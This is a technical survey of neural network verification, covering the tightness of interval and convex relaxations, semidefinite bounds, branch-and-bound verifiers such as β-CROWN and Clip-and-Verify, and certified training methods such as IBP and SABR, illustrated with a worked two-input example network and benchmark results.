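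The second result holds because IBP adds up rises that happen at different inputs. Suppose a network computes |x|, and the interval [−t, t] is so small that, even under the IBP bounds, only neurons whose pre-activation is exactly zero at x = 0 can be unstable. Each neuron's value may rise or fall as x moves from 0 to t, and likewise as x moves from 0 to −t. The IBP upper bound exceeds the neuron's value at x = 0 by at least the sum of its two rises, counting a fall as zero. The IBP lower bound is below that value by at least the sum of its two falls, counting a rise as zero.

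This holds for the input, which rises by t on one side and falls by t on the other. It still holds after a weighted sum, because the sum cannot rise by more than its terms' combined rises, and IBP adds all of those rises. It also holds after a ReLU at zero, because the ReLU keeps the rises and removes the falls. At the output, |x| rises by t in both directions, so the IBP upper bound is at least 2t, while the true maximum is t.

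The two theorems are compatible because the first allows a fixed error δ. If t is smaller than δ, a bound of 2t instead of t is within that error. The first theorem also only requires the network to approximate the function.

Mirman and colleagues also proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true robustness property of those points that IBP cannot prove. The property is chosen after the network, to leave it too little slack, whereas in the approximation theorem the network is built to suit a tolerance that is already fixed.

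In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023), Baader, Müller and colleagues extended the comparison to tighter relaxations. They considered continuous piecewise linear functions, exactly the functions that ReLU networks compute. The table shows whether every function of each kind has a network with exact bounds. The final entry comes from Mao and colleagues.

| Relaxation | Monotone, one input | Convex, one input | Any, one input | Maximum of two inputs |
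|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | no | no | no |
| DeepPoly with a fixed lower slope | yes | yes | left open | no |
| Triangle | yes | yes | left open | no |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes | yes, on [0, 1]² |

The maximum of two numbers is monotone, so its values at two corners of a box give its exact range. Surprisingly, no finite ReLU network that computes it has exact triangle bounds on every box. IBP, and therefore the triangle, would be exact on a network with only non-negative weights, so no such network can compute the maximum.

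Mao and colleagues proved that multi-neuron relaxations have no such restriction. For every continuous piecewise linear function and every convex input region, some network computes the function and has exact bounds on that region. Their impossibility theorem still holds because it concerns networks as given. A verifier usually receives a network that someone else has trained, and the existence of another network that computes the same function with exact bounds does not help it.

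### Semidefinite relaxations

The relaxations so far use linear constraints. A ReLU also has an exact description with a quadratic one. The output a equals max(0, z) precisely when

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a(a − z) = 0.

A semidefinite relaxation introduces a new variable for every product of two quantities in the network and arranges these variables in a matrix. The quadratic constraints are linear in the new variables. The relaxation replaces the requirement that each entry equal its product with the weaker requirement that the matrix be positive semidefinite, which means that the square of any linear combination of the original quantities, computed from the matrix entries, is at least zero. The resulting problem is convex. It also links neurons across all layers, so the theorem on layerwise relaxations does not apply to it.

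In the example network, the quadratic constraints are a1² = a1(x1 + x2) and a2² = a2(x1 − x2). With d = a1 − a2, adding them and rearranging gives

(y − x1)² + (d − x2)² = x1² + x2² ≤ 2.

The second square is at least zero, so y is at most x1 + √2, and therefore at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The basic semidefinite relaxation gives exactly this bound, which is tighter than the triangle relaxation's 3 but looser than the multi-neuron relaxation's 2.

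The doubly non-negative relaxation splits each pre-activation z into a positive part a and a negative part a − z, both non-negative, and adds the constraint that every product of these parts is also non-negative. In the solution that gives 2.41, the product of the two neurons' negative parts is about −0.2. The new constraint excludes that solution, so the doubly non-negative bound is at least 2 and less than 2.41.

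*(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) tested this relaxation on small networks with random weights and two inputs, using 100 networks of each size. The basic semidefinite bounds became looser as the networks grew wider or deeper. The doubly non-negative relaxation matched the exact answer in all but two cases. Whether this holds for large trained networks is unknown. The relaxation can be solved in polynomial time, so it cannot match the exact answer for every network unless NP-hard problems can also be solved in polynomial time.

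The matrix is large because it has a row and a column for every quantity in the network, and a standard solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons each. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues therefore write the matrix as a product of two much thinner ones, which reduces the number of variables but makes the problem non-convex. A solver may then stop at a solution that is not the best one, and its value is not a sound bound, so they add a check that confirms when a solution is the best possible. Depending on the size of the network, the solver found the best solution in 84 to 100 per cent of cases, and the check never accepted a wrong one. But the check currently involves another semidefinite problem as large as the original, so the method as a whole does not yet scale.

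In *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (July 2026) proved that a related relaxation is always exact on some networks with one hidden layer. The relaxation uses sum-of-squares proofs, which show that an output stays below a limit by writing the limit minus the output as a sum of squares plus terms that the network's constraints make non-negative. Proofs of degree at most four give the exact bound if each unstable neuron shares inputs with at most one other and the pair meets two conditions. The shared inputs must affect both neurons through a single weighted sum, and each neuron's private inputs must be able to make its pre-activation positive or negative whatever the values of the shared inputs.

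For example, the neurons ReLU(2·x1 + x3) and ReLU(2·x2 − x3), with all inputs in [−1, 1], meet both conditions. The example network does not, because its two neurons depend on the shared inputs through different sums, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. In an ordinary fully connected layer, every neuron shares its inputs with all the others, so the theorem covers very few trained networks.

A more practical approach uses semidefinite reasoning inside bound propagation. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that full semidefinite relaxations remain too computationally demanding beyond about 10,000 neurons. Their method is mainly for perturbations limited in Euclidean distance, so the input region is a ball. Boxes fit balls badly because, in n dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around a ball are √n times as far from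 the centre as the ball's surface.

A weight matrix turns the ball into a tilted ellipsoid. An earlier method, SDP-CROWN, encloses this ellipsoid in another whose axes line up with the neurons, and the enclosing ellipsoid can be far too wide in some directions. Chiu and colleagues keep the tilted ellipsoid. To avoid solving a large semidefinite problem, they replace its main condition with a stricter one that needs only sums over the rows of a matrix. Any solution that satisfies the stricter condition also satisfies the original, so the bounds remain sound, although they may be looser.

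One test used a classifier of small photographs that had been trained on attacked images, and allowed perturbations of Euclidean length up to 32/255. α-CROWN reached a certified accuracy of 0.5 per cent, SDP-CROWN 9 per cent and the new method 39.5 per cent. The new method took about 25 seconds per image. Chiu and colleagues raised its certified accuracy to 49 per cent by also splitting the queries into cases. Attacks on the classifier set an upper limit of 63.5 per cent for any verifier.

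## How does splitting a query into cases close the gap?

Linear bounds lose precision only at unstable neurons, so a verifier can recover precision by splitting a query into cases with fewer of them. Branch and bound does this only where a bound is too loose. The verifier first bounds the whole query. If that bound does not prove the query, the verifier splits it in two, bounds each part, and keeps splitting the parts it has not yet proved. The query holds once every part is proved.

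### Three cases for the example network

Suppose the query is whether y ≤ 2.5. On the full input square, linear bounds give only y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3, so the program splits on the sign of z1 = x1 + x2. The first ReLU equals 0 when z1 ≤ 0 and equals z1 when z1 ≥ 0. The second ReLU is still bounded above by the line 0.5·z2 + 1 until the program also splits on the sign of z2 = x1 − x2.

| Case | Formula bounding y from above | Largest value | Next step |
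|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | x1 + 2 | 3 | split on z1 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 1 | 2 | proved |
| z1 ≥ 0 | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | 3 | split on z2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 | proved |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 | proved |

Three cases are enough to complete the proof, rather than four for every combination of signs, because the case z1 ≤ 0 doesn't need a second split. Together, the three cases even prove y ≤ 2, which is the true maximum.

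This search is complete for ReLU networks. If k neurons are unstable, then after at most k splits in a row every ReLU's input has a known sign, and a linear program can solve the case exactly. If the search runs out of time, the largest bound among the current cases is still a sound bound for the whole region.

### Splitting the inputs instead

A program can also cut the input region into smaller boxes. For the example network, the half with x1 ≤ 0 gives a bound of 4/3 and the half with x1 ≥ 0 gives 8/3, which is still above 2.5. Halving the second box at x2 = 0 gives a bound of 2.5 on both sides, so three boxes are again enough. A smaller box tightens the bounds on every neuron, and the program needs no extra constraints. But the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so this approach suits controllers with few inputs better than image classifiers.

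Input splitting can also run forever on a true query, such as y ≤ 2. Any box with a corner at (1, 1) and some width in both directions contains points where z2 is positive and points where it is negative. At the corner, z2 is 0 and the upper line lies strictly above the ReLU, so the bound for this box always exceeds 2. Halving the box reduces the excess but never removes it. Splitting on the neurons' signs proved the same query in three cases.

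Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, find the same behaviour in a small network that computes the maximum of two numbers. They cut the input region along slanted lines or planes chosen to fix a neuron's sign. The border between active and inactive is straight for a first-layer neuron but bends for a deeper one, so their tool, DCut, cuts on deeper neurons using their linear bounds. It creates one part where the lower bound is at least zero, one where the upper bound is at most zero, and a third in between where the sign remains unknown. It then rotates the coordinates to line up with the cut and fits a new box around each part.

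On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal, an established tool that halves one input at a time, in 94 per cent of cases. In one case DCut proved 17,532 subproblems where ReluVal proved 621,592, and in another it proved 64 instead of 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 12 per cent of cases, because it solves small linear programs to fit the boxes. It also has no general guarantee of finishing.

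### Adding a split to bound propagation

Splitting on z1 fixes its sign in each case, but ordinary back-substitution ignores this constraint at the last step and takes the maximum or minimum over the whole input box. This did not affect the three-case proof, because every formula reaches its maximum at a point inside its own case. Lower bounds, however, can be too loose. If both neurons are active, y = 2·x1, whose minimum over the square is −2, although y is never negative. A program using only this bound could not prove y ≥ −0.5 in this case, and it would have no neurons left to split.

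Early verifiers solved a linear program for each case, which handles the sign constraints correctly but is slow and hard to run on graphics processors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, showed how to include the constraints in the formula itself. In the case where z1 and z2 are both at least zero, subtracting multiples of them can only make a lower bound smaller, so

y ≥ 2·x1 − β1(x1 + x2) − β2(x1 − x2)

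for any β1 and β2 that are not negative. With both at 0, the minimum over the square is −2. With both at 0.5, the right-hand side becomes x1 and the minimum is −1. With both at 1, everything cancels and the bound is 0, which is exact.

The numbers β1 and β2 are Lagrange multipliers, and the method is called β-CROWN. In a deeper network, the program adds each term when back-substitution reaches the layer with the split neuron. The term changes only the coefficient of that neuron's pre-activation, and back-substitution then continues as usual. The program adjusts the multipliers by gradient steps together with the slopes of the lower lines, as in α-CROWN. Every non-negative choice of multipliers gives a sound bound, and the best choice gives the same bound as the linear program.

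The multipliers also identify cases that contain no inputs. Suppose x1 lies in [0.25, 1] and x2 in [−0.5, 0.5]. Both neurons are then unstable, but they cannot both be inactive, because z1 + z2 = 2·x1 is at least 0.5. If both were inactive, y would be 0, and adding −β·z1 and −β·z2 would give the upper bound −2β·x1, which is at most −0.5β. This bound falls without limit as β grows, so the program can discard the case. On a common benchmark of classifiers for small photographs, Wang and colleagues report that β-CROWN with branch and bound was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programs.

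### Mixed-integer encodings and cutting planes

General-purpose optimisation software can run the same kind of search if the network is written as a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable ReLU with pre-activation z between l and u gets a variable s that is either 0 or 1, and its output a satisfies

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·s, a ≤ z − l(1 − s).

Setting s = 1 forces a = z, and setting s = 0 forces a = 0. If s can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints give exactly the triangle relaxation. The solver starts from this relaxation and branches on the values of s.

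The bounds l and u strongly affect how long this takes. Sosnin and Tsay tested this on 100 controllers with six layers of ten neurons, each applied for four time steps. With IBP bounds, the solver finished 76 of the 100 problems within an hour, averaging 996 seconds on the ones that every method solved. With exact bounds, it finished all 100 and averaged 5.7 seconds, but computing those bounds took another 1,126 seconds. An intermediate method based on linear programs took 85 seconds to compute the bounds and 272 to search, and finished 96 problems. Exact bounds are worth computing mainly when there are several queries about the same controller, since the program can reuse them.

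Mixed-integer solvers also rely on cutting planes, or cuts. A cut is a linear constraint that holds for every real input-output pair but excludes some points the relaxation allows. In the example network, the relaxation reaches y = 3 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, with both neuron outputs at 1.5. The constraints a1 ≤ 1 + x2 and a2 ≤ 1 − x2, which use each neuron's own inputs, exclude this point.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, noticed that fast verifiers sometimes timed out on problems that a mixed-integer solver settled quickly, occasionally without branching. They attributed this to the solver's cuts. Their method, GCP-CROWN, adds cuts to back-substitution with multipliers, much as β-CROWN adds splits. With a multiplier β between 0 and 1 on each of the two cuts above,

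y ≤ a1 + a2 + β(1 + x2 − a1) + β(1 − x2 − a2) = (1 − β)(a1 + a2) + 2β.

The ordinary linear bound on a1 + a2 is 3, so y ≤ 3 − β. Setting β = 1 gives the exact bound of 2 without a split. A cut can combine neurons from any layers and the switch variables s.

GCP-CROWN finds cuts by running a mixed-integer solver with branching turned off. The solver runs on CPUs while branch and bound runs on a GPU. GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every problem in the oval20 benchmark, averaging under five seconds each. On the harder oval21 benchmark, it verified twice as many problems as the best tool in the 2021 competition.

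For larger networks, the mixed-integer solver becomes the obstacle. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) introduces BICCOS, which derives cuts from cases that the search has already proved. For example, suppose the program has proved the case where neuron 1 is active and neuron 2 is inactive. Then no counterexample can have s1 = 1 and s2 = 0, which the inequality s1 − s2 ≤ 0 expresses. The open cases already differ from the proved one in at least one split, so such a cut helps them only if the program can leave out splits that the proof did not need.

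### Shrinking the region with bounds already computed

Verifiers usually take a single number from each linear bound and discard the formula. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, use the formula to remove parts of the input region that need no more work. In the example network, the bound x1 + 2 exceeds 2.5 only where x1 is greater than 0.5, so the query already holds on the rest of the square. If the program keeps only the box with x1 in [0.5, 1], both pre-activations run from −0.5 to 2, and the upper line becomes 0.8z + 0.4. The new bound is

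y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4,

and the proof is finished without a split. This is relaxed clipping. For each constraint, a short formula gives the smallest box around the inputs that remain. The constraint can come from the output bound, as here, or from a split on a neuron.

Complete clipping uses the constraints to tighten the bounds on individual neurons. Zhou and colleagues illustrate it with the pre-activations z1 = x1 − 7·x2 + 6 and z2 = 5·x1 − x2 − 7, where x1 lies in [−1, 2] and x2 in [−2, 1]. Over this box z2 can be as large as 5. In the case z1 ≤ 0, however, subtracting 5·z1 can only increase the value, so

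z2 ≤ z2 − 5·z1 = 34·x2 − 37 ≤ −3.

The second neuron is therefore inactive whenever the first one is, so the program does not have to split on it in that case. With one constraint, the best multiplier is either 0 or a value at which one of the input coefficients is zero, so the program can find it by sorting a short list. With several constraints, the program improves one multiplier at a time. In one comparison, a round of these improvements took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, while a leading linear programming solver limited to ten steps took 2.47 seconds to produce bounds of similar accuracy.

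Earlier verifiers usually computed the hidden-layer bounds once, before the search, and reused them for every case. Repeating the back-substitution for every case would tighten them, but on one network with about 6,000 hidden neurons this takes about 10 seconds per case. Evaluating the stored formulas on a clipped box takes 0.3 seconds.

The table shows the number of subproblems and the total time on three benchmarks where the verifier splits the inputs. α,β-CROWN is the verifier without clipping. The relaxed version clips each half after a split, which removes more than clipping the parent box would.

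| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Relaxed and complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 7.2 million (281 s) | 2.6 million (150 s) | 1.5 million (169 s) |
| Stability of neural controllers | 142 million (115 s) | 66 million (98 s) | 5.3 million (84 s) |
| Networks inside computer systems | 4.4 million (1,581 s) | 2.3 million (1,166 s) | 2.1 million (2,846 s) |

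Complete clipping always left the fewest subproblems, but on the last benchmark it took so long per subproblem that the total time nearly doubled. The gains are largest on hard queries. On one aircraft query, clipping reduced the number of subproblems from 5.5 million to about 112,000 and the time from 19 seconds to 3.6 seconds. Another took 7 seconds with clipping, but α,β-CROWN could not finish it in the two minutes allowed. For a controller that keeps a simulated quadrotor stable, the verifier ran out of time after three days without clipping. With complete clipping, it finished in 22 hours, after 1.1 billion subproblems.

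Image classifiers have too many inputs for input splitting, so the verifiers split on neurons instead. The next table gives the share of test cases each method verified. The last column is an upper limit for any verifier.

| Classifier | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Clip-and-Verify with BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small convolutional | 71.0% | 71.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.5% |
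| Small photographs, larger convolutional | 47.0% | 49.5% | 51.0% | 51.5% | 65.0% |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 59.5% | not run | 60.5% | 65.5% | 84.0% |
| Photographs in 200 classes | 67.5% | not run | 69.0% | 72.0% | 78.5% |

On the 100-class benchmark, adding clipping to β-CROWN reduced the average number of subproblems per verified case from 1,536 to 153, but the average time fell only from 8.2 to 6.6 seconds. Each remaining subproblem takes longer, so the subproblem counts overstate the practical gain. The methods have nearly closed the gap on the digit classifier, but a gap of more than 13 percentage points remains in the second and third rows.

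### Choosing the next split

None of these improvements removes the exponential worst case, which is 2^k final cases for k unstable neurons. Each neuron that a tighter bound stabilises halves the worst case, so stabilising ten of them divides it by 1,024. Typical searches stay far below the worst case. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports search trees of 163 subproblems for a digit classifier with 512 ReLUs and 2,535 for one with 1,024 ReLUs.

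The number of cases a search needs depends partly on which neuron the program splits first. Suppose the example network had a third input x3 in [−1, 1] and an extra term 0.01·ReLU(x3) in its output. Splitting on the sign of x3 first would give bounds of 3 and 3.01 on the two sides, and each side would still need the original three cases, six in total. If the program splits only on z1 and z2, three cases with a bound of 2.01 are enough to prove that the output stays below 2.5.

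A good rule therefore picks the neurons whose relaxation contributes most to the looseness of the output bound. BaBSR, a widely used rule, quickly estimates how much splitting each neuron would improve the bound and picks the neuron with the largest estimate. Filtered smart branching takes the best few candidates from BaBSR, runs bound propagation on the resulting cases, and chooses the neuron whose split improves the bound most. This takes longer, but the choice is based on computed bounds rather than estimates.

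The program must also decide which open case to examine next. The order matters mainly when the query is false, because a single counterexample then ends the search, whereas a true query requires proving every case. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces Oliva, a tool that starts with the cases most likely to contain a counterexample. It gives priority to cases whose bounds violate the limit by a large margin and in which many neurons already have fixed signs, since fixed signs make the relaxation more accurate. A second version sometimes visits less promising cases early, in case the ranking is misleading. On 690 problems, Oliva was up to 25 times faster than earlier tools for images of digits and up to 80 times faster for small photographs, mainly on false queries.

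Ren and colleagues later ran Oliva and α,β-CROWN on the same 500 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. Oliva found counterexamples for 44 problems, compared with 7 for α,β-CROWN, but it proved only 284 queries, compared with 364 for α,β-CROWN.

The BMiner method saves time by computing fewer bounds along each branch of the search tree. Ordinary branch and bound computes a bound after every split, although most of these bounds are still too loose to prove anything. The bounds nearly always improve with each split, so BMiner uses the rate of improvement to estimate how many splits the branch will need, and makes them all before computing the next bound. It then searches nearby for the first point at which the proof succeeds, and puts the side branches it skipped back in the queue. Compared with α,β-CROWN, BMiner reduced the average time by 17 to 29 per cent, depending on the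 network. If it overestimates the number of splits, it has to backtrack, and in the worst case it was 17 per cent slower.

### Reusing conflicts between queries

Many applications send a verifier a series of similar queries about one network. To find the largest ε at which an image classifier is robust, for example, a program tries one value, then a smaller or larger one depending on the answer. Most verifiers start every search from scratch. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) record conflicts, which are combinations of neuron signs that the search has shown to contain no counterexample.

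A conflict from one query remains valid for another if the new input region lies inside the old one and the new query forbids no outputs that the old one allowed. For example, a conflict found at ε = 0.1 still holds at ε = 0.05, but not necessarily at ε = 0.2. At each step of the new search, a solver for true-or-false constraints compares the current signs with the stored conflicts. If the signs include a whole conflict, the program drops the case. If they match all but one sign of a conflict, the remaining neuron must have the opposite sign, so the program sets it without trying both.

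When the task was to find the largest safe ε for digit images, reusing conflicts reduced the average time from 316 to 234 seconds, and the program finished 185 of 1,000 images instead of 160. The gain was larger for queries about a controller for docking a spacecraft, where the average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds. For these queries, the program splits the input region whenever a query times out, and each smaller region inherits all of its parent's conflicts because it lies inside the parent. When Elsaleh and colleagues used the method to find small sets of pixels that determine a classifier's answer, the program reached small sets sooner, but the final sets were only about 0.5 per cent smaller.

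## Can a network be trained so that its composed bounds are tight?

Case splitting recovers lost precision one query at a time, and only if the search finishes. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a seven-layer convolutional network on attacked images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At ε = 2/255, the network withstood a strong attack on 72 per cent of the test images, but a branch-and-bound verifier given 1,000 seconds per image could not prove robustness for any of the first ten. Certified training instead changes the network, by putting proved bounds into the training loss so that training favours weights for which the bounds are good enough to prove robustness.

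### Putting the bound into the loss

A classifier normally trains on the cross-entropy loss. If t is the correct class and s_i is the score of class i, this loss is

ln(1 + sum over wrong classes i of exp(s_i − s_t)).

The training loss is close to zero when the correct class's score, s_t, is far above every other class's score, s_i. Certified training replaces each difference s_i − s_t with an upper bound proved for the whole input region. Because the loss increases with each difference, the resulting value is at least as large as the loss at any input in the region.

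Suppose the output y of the example network is the score of a wrong class, and the correct class has a constant score of 2.5. The classifier is then right on the whole input square, because y never exceeds 2.

| Value used for y | y | Difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the centre (0, 0) | 0 | −2.5 | 0.08 |
| True maximum | 2 | −0.5 | 0.47 |
| IBP upper bound | 4 | 1.5 | 1.70 |

Training on the last value lowers the IBP bound, and one way to lower it is to shrink the weights on x2. Suppose the pre-activations are x1 + w·x2 and x1 − w·x2. As w falls from 1 to 0, the IBP bound of 2 + 2w falls from 4 to 2 while the true maximum stays at 2, so the tightness rises from 0.5 to 1. But the network also loses information about x2. With w = 1, the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1) give the outputs 0 and 1, and with w = 0 they both give 0. If the correct label depended on x2, the network would make more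 mistakes.

Gowal and colleagues train on a mixture of the two losses,

κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (IBP loss),

and change both κ and ε during training. They start with κ = 1 and lower it slowly, typically to 1/2, and they raise ε from 0 to its target. At ε = 0 the bounds equal the scores, so the two losses are the same. The warm-up matters because the IBP boxes of an untrained deep network can be thousands of times too wide, and training was unstable without a schedule. Early schedules took hundreds of passes through the training data. Shi and colleagues shortened them in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) by scaling the initial weights so that the boxes do not grow from layer to layer, and by adding a penalty that keeps active and inactive neurons in balance during the warm-up.

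The IBP loss takes little computation. On a small digit classifier, each pass through the data took Gowal and colleagues 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP and 8.5 seconds with training on attacked images. An earlier method that trains with linear bounds took two minutes per pass.

After training, the simplest bounds, those from IBP, were often nearly as good as an exact solver. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, IBP failed to certify 68.4 per cent of the test images and the solver failed on 68.0 per cent. The difference was larger at ε = 2/255, where IBP failed on 55.9 per cent and the solver on 50.0 per cent.

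### Why do the loosest bounds train the best networks?

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same digit classifier with several kinds of bounds and found that tighter bounds mostly gave worse networks. This is surprising, because tighter bounds exaggerate the worst case less. To rank the bounds by tightness, they applied each to a normally trained network, plotted the share of images certified against ε, and took the area under the curve.

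| Bounds used in training | Precision score | Certified at ε = 0.3 after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN or DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% |

hBox carries exact formulas through stable neurons and uses intervals at unstable ones. It is strictly tighter than IBP, so it certifies every image that IBP certifies on the same network. The best network for hBox must therefore be at least as good as the best network for IBP, and Jovanović and colleagues prove this for any such pair of relaxations. Since hBox still scored three points lower than IBP, the optimiser must have found worse weights.

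They trace the difficulty to two properties of the loss. One is discontinuity, which appears in the example network when a constant b is added to both pre-activations. If b is slightly below zero, each neuron's interval extends further below zero than above it, so CROWN uses lower lines of slope 0, and its lower bound on y is 0. If b is slightly above zero, CROWN switches to slope 1 and the bound drops to −2 + 2b. Following the gradient there raises b, although lowering b to just below zero would improve the bound by almost 2. A method that follows gradients cannot detect this improvement.

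Bounds from hBox jump when a neuron becomes unstable. For x1 in [0.5, 1] and x2 in [−0.5, 0.5], hBox gives the exact range [1, 2] at b = 0. With b just below zero, both neurons are unstable and the interval widens to almost [0, 3].

DeepZ has no such jumps, but it is sensitive, meaning that its loss depends on the weights in a strongly nonlinear way even over short distances. The gradient therefore poorly predicts how a training step will change the loss. IBP is continuous and insensitive. When Jovanović and colleagues modified the tighter relaxations to improve one property, they often made another worse.

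If the problem is optimisation, a smoother loss should help. Balauca and colleagues tested this in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024). They smoothed out the jumps in the loss by averaging it over small random changes to the weights, which made training with tight relaxations workable. This result supports the optimisation explanation but has not yet changed practice. Mao, Balauca and Vechev still describe IBP as the most effective relaxation for training.

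### Mixing bounds with attacks

The IBP loss overestimates the worst-case loss, while adversarial training underestimates it because it uses the loss at a single input found by an attack. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the input in the direction that increases the loss and keeps it inside the region. Since 2022, the leading methods have combined the two estimates.

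SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in *Certified Training* (2022), runs an attack and then applies IBP to a small box around the input it finds. The box has radius λε, with λ between 0 and 1, and lies inside the original region. For the example network with λ = 0.1, the attack might find (0.9, 0). IBP on the box of radius 0.1 around this point gives y ≤ 2.2, much closer to the true maximum of 2 than the full IBP bound of 4. But if the attack stalled at (0, 0), IBP on the small box would give 0.4, far below the true maximum.

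*TAPS* (2023) splits the network in two, using IBP for the first part and then running an attack on the second part within the box that IBP produced. The overestimate from the first part and the underestimate from the second partly cancel.

MTL-IBP, from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), is a weighted average,

(1 − α) · (loss at the attacked input) + α · (IBP loss).

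In the example, α = 0.1 gives a loss of 0.60 if the attack succeeds, compared with a true worst case of 0.47.

| Loss | Computed from | True upper bound on the worst case? |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | intervals over the whole region | yes |
| CROWN-IBP | intervals for hidden layers, linear bounds for the output | yes |
| SABR | intervals over a small box around an attack | no |
| TAPS | intervals for early layers, an attack on later ones | no |
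| MTL-IBP | average of an attack and intervals | only if α = 1 |

Gowal and colleagues' mixture with the ordinary loss is also an upper bound only when κ = 0. None of this affects the final proofs, because a sound verifier checks the network after training. But networks trained with such losses are harder to verify. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retrained networks with published settings for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and certified them with CROWN alone. The SABR network reached 46 per cent certified accuracy, compared with the published 63 per cent using branch and bound. The IBP network reached 53 per cent, matching the published figure. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) found that IBP could certify almost no images on an 18-layer residual network trained with SABR or similar losses.

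### What IBP training does to a network

The optimisation argument explains why tighter bounds do badly in training, but not why such loose ones do well. Mao and colleagues answer this by measuring tightness after training a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The table gives the network's tightness, clean accuracy (the share of unperturbed test images it labels correctly) and certified accuracy. COLT runs attacks inside zonotope relaxations and uses no IBP bounds, while IBP-R adds a light IBP penalty to adversarial training. The accuracies for both methods come from earlier publications.

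| Training | ε | Tightness | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (adversarial) | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not given |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD (adversarial) | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not given |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
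| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

After adversarial training at 2/255, the IBP boxes are about a thousand times too wide. After IBP training they are about 1.25 times too wide, so training has adapted the network to the crude method used to bound it. Mao and colleagues also prove, for linear networks and under a technical condition, that the perturbation's contribution to the IBP gradient pushes training towards tighter boxes.

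Clean accuracy falls with every increase in tightness. A tightness near 1 requires weights close to the sign pattern under which IBP is exact, and that pattern limits what the network can compute.

At 2/255 this restriction goes further than robustness requires, since IBP-R certifies the most images even though its tightness is only 0.033. When Mao and colleagues lowered λ in SABR from 1, both clean and certified accuracy improved until λ reached 0.4, where the tightness dropped below 0.5. Tightness depended far more on the size λε of the small box than on ε itself. Mao, Balauca and Vechev found that at small ε the networks with the best certified accuracy consistently had the lowest tightness. They found no such pattern at 8/255, where the two tightest networks in the table above certify the most images.

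IBP training also leaves fewer unstable neurons, which are the ones a verifier splits on. On digits at ε = 0.1, Mao, Balauca and Vechev found about a third as many unstable neurons after IBP training as after a strong form of adversarial training.

### Width helps more than depth

Adding layers normally lets a network fit its training data better. But when Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at seven layers. Tightness dropped quickly up to seven layers and then rose, which suggests that training had to restrict the deeper networks more strongly to keep their bounds from becoming too loose.

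By contrast, as width increased from half to 16 times the standard, the certified share of the training images kept rising, though by less each time. This fits the pattern in untrained networks, where tightness falls exponentially with depth but only with the square root of width.

A narrow layer also widens the intervals by itself. Suppose the data vary in only 100 directions within a much larger input space. A linear network that compresses each input to 100 numbers and then reconstructs it can reproduce every data point perfectly. But for randomly oriented data, Mao and colleagues' formulas give IBP output intervals about 64 times as wide as the input intervals, and even the smallest correct box is about 8 times as wide. If the hidden layer were as wide as the input, the network could copy each value separately and the intervals would not grow.

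Widening a network improves certified accuracy on test images only slightly. At 2/255, doubling the width raised it from 55.9 to 56.2 per cent for IBP and from 62.8 to 63.3 per cent for SABR. At 8/255, it rose by 0.8 points for SABR and fell by 0.2 for IBP. Kaulen and colleagues also got very good results from a wider seven-layer network, but for SABR more than half of the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy came from the standard width. They allowed the verifier only 300 seconds per image in that test, which may have favoured smaller networks.

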